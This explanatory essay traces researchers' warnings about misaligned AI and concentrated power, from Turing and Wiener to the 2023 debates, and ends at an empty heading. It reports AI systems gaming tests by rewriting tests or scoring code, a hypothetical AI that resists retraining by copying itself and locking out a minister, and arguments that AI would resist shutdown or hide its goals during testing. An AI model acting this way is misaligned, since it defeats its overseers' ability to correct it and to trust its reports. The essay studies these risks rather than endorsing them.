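# Warnings from leading AI researchers about misaligned AI and concentrated power

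## Two warnings and how they differ

Since the 1950s, and far more often since 2023, prominent artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have warned the public about two dangers. One is that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that people will be unable to stop them. The other is that a few people, companies or governments will use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. The same people often give both warnings, sometimes in the same sentence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own unreleased systems, describes a risk that AI systems "or the humans controlling them" could seize government power. But the arguments for the two warnings differ, and a reader can accept one and reject the other.

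The first warning is about misalignment. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers or users did not intend. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) compared the problem to hiring a highly competent contractor who satisfies the letter of the contract but violates its spirit, leaving the client with something they never wanted. Most misalignment is minor, such as a chatbot that flatters its users.

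Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems, is far more serious than misalignment alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, names three conditions for it. The systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to do so, and people must have deployed them where they can do damage. Misalignment meets only the second condition, so a misaligned chatbot with no access to anything important is just a nuisance. Some experts think the worst cases could end in human extinction, and others find such outcomes implausible. Writers on the subject call the risk of extinction an existential risk, a term that also covers any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

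Concentration of power means that a few people, companies or states gain economic, political or military power that others can no longer check. This can happen without any AI system malfunctioning. A very large company that still answers to courts, regulators and competitors does not meet the definition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which one country, company or person holds almost all power.

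### Why training can produce behaviour nobody asked for

The case for worrying about misalignment starts from how developers make AI models. They train a modern model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. The model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. An automatic procedure changes the weights when the network makes mistakes. In the first stage, pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, usually for weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. The second stage, post-training, shapes what it does with that knowledge. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For conversation, the score usually comes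 from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes tests.

The weak point is the score. Developers want honest answers and working software, and they can measure only stand-ins for these. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the gap as

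Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where x is the request, y the model's answer, r\* the value of that answer by the developers' real standard, and r̃ the score it receives. Early in training the two mostly rise together. But the procedure pushes only on r̃, and strong pushing eventually leads to unusual answers that score well and are worth little. A valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same mark from a flawed checker, and the fabricated one can be easier to produce. Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. AI researchers call it reward hacking.

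In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) collected examples for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long associated with warnings about misalignment. In an early one, a simulated boat sped in circles collecting bonus items and never finished its race. Language models have done this in subtler ways. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were right, without making them right more often. The evaluator METR found models rewriting the tests or the scoring code (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Telling them to stop did little. In figures that Rogero reproduces, models reward hacked in 80% of attempts with METR's original prompt, 70% with "Please do not reward hack" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's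 designer probably intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests.

Training can also teach an AI the wrong goal when every score is correct. Researchers trained an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction) to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

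Such cases show that capable models do things nobody asked for, even against explicit instructions. Better-built tests reduce the cheating, though *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that more reinforcement learning did not correct it, and benchmarks give conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cheating on a test is also far from resisting shutdown. Bengio and most other researchers who fear loss of control connect the two by arguing that, whatever a system's goal is, the system will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and gathering resources.

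### One country, three cases

Suppose a country hands its administrative and military work to a million copies of one capable AI. The copies assess taxes, issue permits, plan supply routes and fly drones. A million is a low figure by some estimates. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) expect the largest AI company of 2030 to have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computing speed range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If AI by then used computation as efficiently as a brain does, those chips could run between one million and ten billion copies around the clock.

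In the first case the copies pursue a goal of their own. Suppose training rewarded them for a low recorded crime rate, and they came to pursue that as their goal. During testing, their behavior looked exactly like good policing. Once in office, they begin to delete crime reports. A minister notices and orders them retrained. Retraining would replace their goal, so they stall, copy themselves to other computers and lock the minister out. Nobody told them to do this, and the president is as helpless as everyone else. This is misalignment, and it becomes loss of control if no one can reverse it.

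In the second case, the copies obey one person, the president, and never misunderstand an order. When the president tells them to cancel an election and arrest the judges who object, they do it by the evening, and an engineer who inspected them would find no malfunction.

A president with a million obedient copies of an AI system would no longer need people who can refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that governments have always had to keep their police and soldiers reasonably content, because those forces can overthrow a ruler or stand aside while others do, and because individual officers can decline an order. Officials can refuse too. Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

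In the third case the copies follow public rules that courts can enforce. When ordered to cancel the election, they refuse and record the order. If the president claims that an emergency law permits the order, a judge can examine the record and issue a ruling that binds both the president and the copies. Besides good engineering, this requires legislators to write rules that bind the head of state and to make sure that the head of state cannot quietly rewrite them. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

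They concede that the rules would be hard to write, since laws are often ambiguous and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of their scenarios, the military trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority. A country could move from the third case to the second that way without anyone choosing it.

If researchers solved misalignment completely, the first case would disappear, but the second and third would remain, because in both the copies do what the people in charge of them intend. Reliable obedience may even make the second case more likely, since a would-be dictator has little use for an army that pursues its own goals. Davidson and colleagues therefore hold that the danger of a coup exists whether or not anyone learns to align AI. They add that a plotter whose AI systems were secretly misaligned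 might win power and then lose it to those systems.

This depends partly on how misalignment is defined. Some writers use a wider definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, also calls a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with the intentions of society as a whole, and by that standard the president's loyal army is misaligned too. The wider definition does not make the political problem easier, because a method for making a model do what its developer wants does not determine who the developer is or whom that person answers to.

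The remedies can also conflict. Restricting the most capable AI to a few trusted people or organizations gives them power that could threaten democracy, as Bengio warned in 2023. But spreading it widely makes it harder to restrain. For instance, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the model after its release.

### Who counts as a leading researcher

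Here, a leading researcher is someone who has won a major scientific prize, written heavily cited work, or held a senior scientific post at a frontier company (one that builds the most capable AI models of its time). Four such people come up repeatedly.

- Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind today's models. He also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.
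- Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the same Turing Award and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain.
- Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award, worked for Meta in 2023, when he publicly disagreed with the warnings that the other two had signed.
- Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI and later wrote *Human Compatible*, a book about the alignment problem.

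Their standing is weak evidence for any forecast they make. A prize rewards work already done, and a forecast of catastrophe depends on a good deal besides computer science. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, made this visible by splitting the forecast into four probabilities. P_A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. Given that, P_B is the chance that someone deliberately sets such an AI a catastrophic task, and P_C the chance that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P_D is the chance that existing defences protect us anyway. The overall risk, if society changes nothing, is then roughly

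P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

Two people could agree about the pace of AI research, both putting P_A at 50%, and still reach very different estimates of the risk. If one puts P_B and P_C at 10% each and gives the defences a 90% chance of working, the risk is about 1%. If the other puts P_B and P_C at 90% each and gives the defences a 10% chance, it is about 45%. Deep learning expertise helps in estimating P_A and, to some extent, P_C, but P_B is a question about human malice, and P_D is a question for specialists in fields such as computer security and public health. Bengio wrote that answering the four questions takes a background in several fields.

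Even on P_A, the experts' record is unsteady. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led Bengio to shorten his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited by Davidson and colleagues, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, ranged from 2047 to 2116 depending on how the question defined it. The three people who shared a prize for the same body of work disagree about where that work leads. Bengio reads the disagreement as a sign of great uncertainty and a reason for more research, which seems fair, though it doesn't show how large the risk is.

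There is still some reason to listen to these researchers. They know what current methods can do and what is missing, often before the public does, and they can spot a bad technical argument. Bengio also mentions the industry's commercial interests and how hard it is for a scientist to accept that a life's work might do severe harm, so a warning from someone in that position deserves a little extra weight. These reasons support the first warning more than the second, because whether a score can drift away from what its designers wanted is a question within the researchers' own field. Whether a president would use a loyal machine army is a question for historians and political scientists. An AI researcher can speak with authority on only one part of it, which is whether machines could soon replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused.

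## Warnings from computing pioneers, 1950 to 2014

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped lay the foundations of computing, warned about intelligent machines twice in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, he described machines that would learn from experience and improve. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes his view that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another talk from that year, in which Turing considered "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even if that worked, he said, people would feel "greatly humbled".

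Turing did not explain in these passages why a more intelligent machine would end up in charge of people instead of serving them. Norbert Wiener offered an explanation nine years later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in the journal *Science*. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

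Wiener worried that machines would do exactly what people told them to. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. An army that trains a machine to fight a nuclear war has to use a war game, because it cannot train the machine on real wars. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may achieve a victory under those rules that the country does not survive. Wiener concluded that people had better check whether "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. AI researchers now study the gap between the programmed purpose and the intended one as reward hacking.

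An owner who notices the bottles in time can stop the line, but Wiener also warned that a machine may act too quickly for that. He compared its operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. The operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it until it is too late.

### Samuel's reply

Wiener's best evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple program of this kind rates each possible move by adding up features of the resulting position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move:

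V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, and each w is a weight, a number that sets how much that feature matters. If the programmer keeps the weights fixed, the program always plays in the same style. A learning program reviews its past games and changes the weights to the values that best separate wins from losses. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it.

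Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the best-known program of this kind, and American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that it soon began beating him. Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* that September. A machine "does not possess a will", he wrote in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, and apart from occasional malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer chose.

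Samuel was right about where the program's behaviour came from. He had written the rule for changing the weights, and every later weight followed from that rule and the games played. But he could not use the rule to predict the program's next move, since he would not have lost to it if he could. Wiener had already addressed this objection in his article. He accepted that people could probably come to understand any machine they built, but pointed out that they might do so only after it had finished its task. His argument also applies to machines without a will, such as the bottle factory.

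I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, also thought Samuel's defence was becoming outdated. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called it a cliché that had been useful for explaining early computers to beginners. By then programs were proving elementary theorems, sometimes more neatly than their programmers would have. Good suggested elsewhere that a machine makes a judgement of its own when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision.

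Samuel did not change his position. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in comments on an older Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern as an "almost paranoid obsession". In Samuel's view, Wiener had died too early, in 1964, to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". Samuel's judgment was fair for the computers of 1981, most of which followed fixed instructions and learned nothing, but it doesn't settle much about machines that do learn.

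### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good wrote that if machines learned to design machines, the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. Later writers quote the version of this idea in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. People can build an "ultraintelligent" machine, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Most writers now call this superintelligence.
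2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

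Good supported the first premise with only a rough argument about cost. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody needs a machine with human intelligence, because people can make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The step from the third to the fourth is weaker, because it assumes that improvements do not become much harder to find. If the first redesign adds 10 points to a machine's ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one nearly as large, or larger, or much quicker to find, and Good did not show that this would happen. An editor's note printed after his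 1962 essay raised a related doubt, that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. A modern version of the argument appeared in 2026, with measurements of how much AI research AI systems already do.

His predicted dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that someone would build the machine in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that this would happen before the end of the century.

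The condition in the fifth step has been a bigger problem than the dates. A machine's advice on how to control it is useful only if the machine is already honest and cooperative, and making it so is most of what people would want the advice for. In 1959 Good had written that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he offered no method. He also proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because rival machines might come into conflict. He didn't say what would keep the people in charge of it honest.

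Good opened the 1965 paper by writing that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected by 1998 that "survival" should read "extinction", and thought that international competition would prevent anyone from stopping.

### Weizenbaum on computers and institutions

Warnings about concentrated power are as old as warnings about control. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener wrote that the founders of his field were in a moral position that was "not very comfortable" (reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*). He wrote that they were contributing to the concentration of power, and he saw only a slight hope that the good their work did would outweigh this.

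In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. People's reactions to it led him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). *Computer power conserves power* (2021) quotes passages in which he agreed that the computer had arrived "just in time" for American institutions after the Second World War, and asked what it had been in time for. Armed forces and large companies had more information than their staffs could handle. One memorandum to the US Navy argued that a human organization could not pass messages quickly enough for modern air warfare. Weizenbaum argued that the institutions could have given more decisions to smaller, local units, but computers let them keep deciding everything at the centre and so escape the pressure to change.

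Weizenbaum had helped design a computer system for the Bank of America. He told ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, that without computers the growing number of cheques might have forced banks to decentralize. He said this had worried him "not in the slightest" at the time, because the technical problems were hard and solving them was too much fun.

The weakness of this case is that it relies on what might have happened. Nobody can observe what banks would have done without computers, and they could perhaps have hired more clerks and kept the same structure. Weizenbaum's claim is also milder than a warning about coups, since he was describing how institutions kept power they already had. But the mechanism resembles the one in the example of the president with a million obedient AI copies, because in both cases whoever can get the work done by machine has less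 need to share decisions with other people.

His other main claim was that people should not hand certain decisions to computers, however capable the computers become. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he quoted his own book as saying that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer might reach, although critics often took him to mean that computers could never be very intelligent. He argued that a computer learns about the world through experiences unlike a person's, so its intelligence will remain alien in some human matters. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his distinction between deciding, which is calculation that a programmer can eventually automate, and choosing, which takes judgement, including compassion and wisdom.

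John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who named artificial intelligence, was not persuaded. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy saw no objection to a computer psychotherapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a machine's patients would learn to see themselves as objects. Better computers would not have resolved their disagreement, which was about whether a good result is enough.

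They also argued about surveillance. The Defense Department was funding speech recognition research, and Weizenbaum predicted that governments would use the technology to eavesdrop. He cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency already used computers to sort intercepted cables and telex messages, and he thought only technical limits kept it from doing the same with telephone calls.

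McCarthy attributed much of Weizenbaum's book to "new left" politics, and in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) he invited Weizenbaum to debate him. Buchanan, another Stanford computer scientist, was kinder in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought that even readers who already understood computers could use the book's challenge to sharpen their moral criteria.

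### Instrumental goals

By the 2000s the people developing Good's argument mostly worked outside mainstream AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues started from Good's 1965 paper and wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Good had treated the machine's cooperation as a proviso, but Yudkowsky considered it the main problem, which people had to solve before anyone built the machine.

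In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had done academic work on machine learning, imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would resist being switched off because it would win fewer games, not because it fears death.

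Researchers call such aims instrumental goals because a system pursues them to help achieve something else. For many goals, a system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running than if someone switches it off. A system that picks whichever action makes success most likely will therefore choose to keep running, if it can do so with little effort. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money and computing power, and to keeping its goal unchanged. These are "subsidiary intentions" of the kind Samuel had described in 1960. He thought they were harmless because they derive from what the programmer asked for, while Omohundro thought they were dangerous for much the same reason.

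The argument applies only to machines that plan ahead, account for the possibility of being switched off, and can act to prevent it. Samuel's checkers program could only move pieces on a board, so it could not have protected its power supply however well it played. A designer might also build a system whose goals don't extend beyond its current task, or one that treats an attempt to switch it off as a sign that it has misunderstood its goal.

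Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought these ideas together in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind. He added that a misaligned system might behave well while it was weak, to avoid being corrected, and stop behaving well once it was strong enough. If he was right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good goals. Bostrom also warned that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, which would be dangerous even if the machine did as its owners wished.

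The book sold well and impressed Elon Musk and Bill Gates. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, many prominent AI researchers found its basic views implausible, or thought they distracted from the benefits and moral problems of existing systems. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

They had some reason for this. Robots of the time could barely open doors, and earlier forecasts, including Good's, had not come true. The arguments were about machines that nobody could build, so no experiment could test them. The subject also had an embarrassing association with science fiction. Good had complained in 1965 that hardly anyone outside the genre discussed the intelligence explosion, and Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), published in *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice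 and Frankenstein's monster. But the robots' limitations showed only that the danger was not close, not whether a far more capable system would resist correction. Researchers who expected to build such systems eventually had reason to want an answer.

### Stuart Russell in 2014

Many AI researchers had learned the subject from Stuart Russell's textbook, so he was harder to dismiss as an outsider. In spring 2014 he and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published an article in *The Independent* on the risks of superintelligent machines. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They also complained that there was little serious research on the question, and compared this to hearing that an alien civilization would arrive in a few decades and just telling it to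 call when it got here.

That November, in a comment for the website Edge, Russell gave a more technical reason for concern, which didn't require the machine to be conscious or malicious. He argued that if an outcome depends on n quantities but the machine's objective includes only k of them, the machine will often push the other n − k to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score and may raise it slightly. In Wiener's factory, the objective includes the number of bottles but not the owner's cash, so the machine spends all the cash. Russell, like Wiener, mentioned the sorcerer's apprentice.

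Unlike the earlier critics, Russell asked his colleagues to change the goal of the field, from building intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. Weizenbaum, for example, had wanted them to avoid some kinds of work. Russell compared his proposal to nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containing the reaction as part of their ordinary work rather than as a separate ethical speciality. In January 2015 he and many other AI researchers signed an open letter calling for this kind of research.

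## Two separate debates, 2015 to 2022

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, published the January 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a week after its AI conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories include Russell, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Oren Etzioni, who had spoken of a "Frankenstein complex", also signed.

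People with such different views could sign the same letter because it committed them to very little. They agreed that AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and recommended research to that end. The letter doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or who would own the systems, so a signature is poor evidence that the signer was alarmed. But within days Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

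### Ng's reply

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply a few weeks later. In an interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said it might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it now. He worried more that machines would displace workers faster than industrialization had displaced farm labourers. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng was still using the Mars comparison in March 2016.

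Ng's evidence came from machine translation. Programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was right that the programs learned inefficiently, but an inefficient learner can still become very capable with enough data and computing power, which is roughly what AI companies provided over the next decade. Russell also had not warned about machines turning evil, and a machine can do harm without malice, as Wiener's bottle factory does when it bankrupts its owner.

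Russell later offered a different comparison, to people planning a move to Mars without considering what they will breathe there. That seems closer to the real situation, since several companies were openly trying to build human-level AI. But it doesn't answer Ng's other point, that nobody yet knew how to do useful work on the problem.

### The Asilomar principles and Russell's proposal

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, and published the 23 principles for AI that at least 90% of participants supported. One was that AI systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures. Another was that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, "rather than one state or organization". The document included both warnings, but the principles were voluntary and included no way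 to stop a state or organization that ignored them.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed that engineers stop giving machines fixed objectives. Instead, a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, which it would initially be uncertain about and would learn from people's behavior. He argued that such a machine would let people switch it off, because it would treat the attempt as evidence that it had misjudged what they wanted.

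Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley had worked this out as a small game. A machine has a plan whose value to its owner is u, and it doesn't know u. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the owner decide. If the owner allows good plans and stops bad ones, the expected values are:

- act at once: E[u]
- switch off: 0
- propose and wait: E[max(u, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the owner blocks the bad outcomes and allows the good ones. Suppose the machine estimates an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. On average, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, while waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

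The advantage of waiting depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e, which is less than 4 once e is more than one third. A machine that estimates people are wrong that often would expect to do better by ignoring them. The advantage also disappears if the machine becomes certain about u. Russell's proposal therefore works only if the machine's uncertainty lasts and is well founded, and nobody had shown how to guarantee that in a large neural network. Companies began training models on human judgements of their answers, which resembles the part of his proposal about learning from people, but this training does not by itself make a model uncertain about its goal.

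Russell also saw that a machine designed to serve only its owner's preferences would harm other people whenever the owner didn't mind. So he wanted machines to weigh everyone's preferences, though a president who wanted to cancel an election would have no reason to buy a machine that did.

### Warnings about the companies

Bengio did not become publicly alarmed about loss of control until 2023. In 2017, Axios' *Artificial intelligence pioneer calls for the breakup of Big Tech* reported his view that the concentration of wealth and power in the largest technology companies was "dangerous for democracy". The headline is a little stronger than his quoted answer. When the reporter asked whether the companies should be broken up by governments, he replied that governments should enforce antitrust law and had become "so meek in front of companies".

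Bengio thought that AI naturally favours whoever is ahead. A company with more customers collects more data, which improves its products and attracts more customers, and the best scientists want to work in the best laboratories. The resulting wealth gives the company political power. He was only partly right about how hard it would be to catch up. OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, became a serious rival to those companies, but it relied on Microsoft's money to do so. In 2025 it contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services (Fortune, 2025).

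Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued more broadly in *Nature* in 2020 that experts should ask how an AI system shifts power. They had become used to asking whether a system was fair or did good, a test so vague that Kalluri thought almost any system could pass it. A face recognition program that is equally accurate for every ethnic group is fair in one sense, but police can use it to identify everyone at a protest, which they could not do before. Kalluri wanted the people whom such systems monitor and sort to have a say in building them. It is hard to determine how a system shifts power because there is no agreed way to measure power, but trying to do so reveals harms that a test of accuracy misses.

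Meredith Whittaker had organized protests by Google employees and co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argued that the decade's celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies controlled, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Universities that wanted to do leading research therefore depended on those companies, which could influence what the public learned about AI. She compared this to the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters.

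Whittaker probably understated the role of new ideas. Bender, Gebru and colleagues noted in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that an older kind of language model had gained little from more parameters, while transformers, a newer design, kept improving as they grew. Without the transformer, the companies' extra computers would have been less useful. But once researchers had the design, whoever could afford the largest model had a great advantage, which supports her main point.

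### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote their paper as language models were growing very quickly. The largest had gone from 8.3 billion parameters in 2019 to about 1.6 trillion in 2021. Bender and her colleagues asked who benefited from this growth and who was harmed by it, since large models use a great deal of energy and climate change hurts poor countries first. For example, they asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, to bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, their own language.

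They also objected to how developers collected training text. The internet overrepresents young people and rich countries, and filtering can narrow the range of views further, so a larger dataset is not necessarily more representative. They wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document. They called the models "parrots" in the title because they thought the models only manipulate the form of language without understanding it, and they warned that people readily see meaning in fluent text anyway.

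The last argument now looks the weakest. By 2026 language models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so any lack of understanding has limited them less than a reader in 2021 might have expected. The questions about who is harmed and who benefits don't depend on that argument. The energy figures need some care, however, because the most striking one, 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, is an estimate for a procedure that searches through many possible network designs. The paper also cites a much smaller estimate for training one ordinary model of the time, about the energy of a flight across America.

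In late 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She set conditions for complying and said she would arrange to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru said it had fired her. VentureBeat also described it as a firing and quoted Google employees who called it retaliation after "unprecedented research censorship". Google's head of AI said the paper had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Reviewers commonly make this kind of criticism, and authors usually answer it by revising. The dispute was a direct example of what Whittaker described, at the company with perhaps the most influence over the field, though one dispute can't establish how the whole industry treats its critics.

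### Why the two groups stayed apart

By this time the researchers who worried about misalignment had little to do with those who worried about company power, although their subjects overlapped. Critics of the companies could point to contracts, biased software and people who had lost jobs or benefits. The misalignment researchers, who feared loss of control, had arguments about future machines, supported by small demonstrations such as the boat that circled for bonus items. The companies' critics thought this looked like science fiction, while the misalignment researchers thought existing harms were a poor guide to what a superintelligence might do.

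People also disagreed about how much weight to give the distant future. Bostrom had argued that because so many people could live in the future, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any other good. Someone who accepts this can agree that biased hiring software is unjust and still think it a minor problem. But Kate Crawford, another co-founder of AI Now, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men. She said an artificial "apex predator" might really be the biggest threat to them, while people who already faced discrimination were in danger now. In an interview with Hao (2021), *Stop talking about AI ethics. It’s time to talk about power*, she called the assumption that computers are like human brains the field's "great original sin".

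Crawford's remark explains why a certain group might find the subject interesting, but it has no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off. Bostrom's calculation has a similar weakness. It shows how much reducing the risk would matter, but not that any particular research reduces it.

Money made cooperation harder. Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for much of the early work on misalignment, and both had invested in DeepMind. Critics of concentrated power saw people like them as part of the problem. The critics had funding troubles too, since many worked for technology companies or at universities that took the companies' money. Gebru told VentureBeat that AI research needed alternatives to corporate and military funding, and in 2021 she founded an independent institute with grants from charitable foundations.

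The two groups also wanted different things from the companies. Most of those worried about misalignment wanted the companies to do more safety research, and many took jobs there to do it. The others wanted governments, employees and the public to restrain the companies, and they could see a safety team as a way of making a powerful company look responsible. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, argued in 2019 that dividing the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake. Their advice had little effect, and the groups were still divided in 2023, when Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots," criticized a letter calling for a pause in AI development.

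### OpenAI and the "AGI dictatorship"

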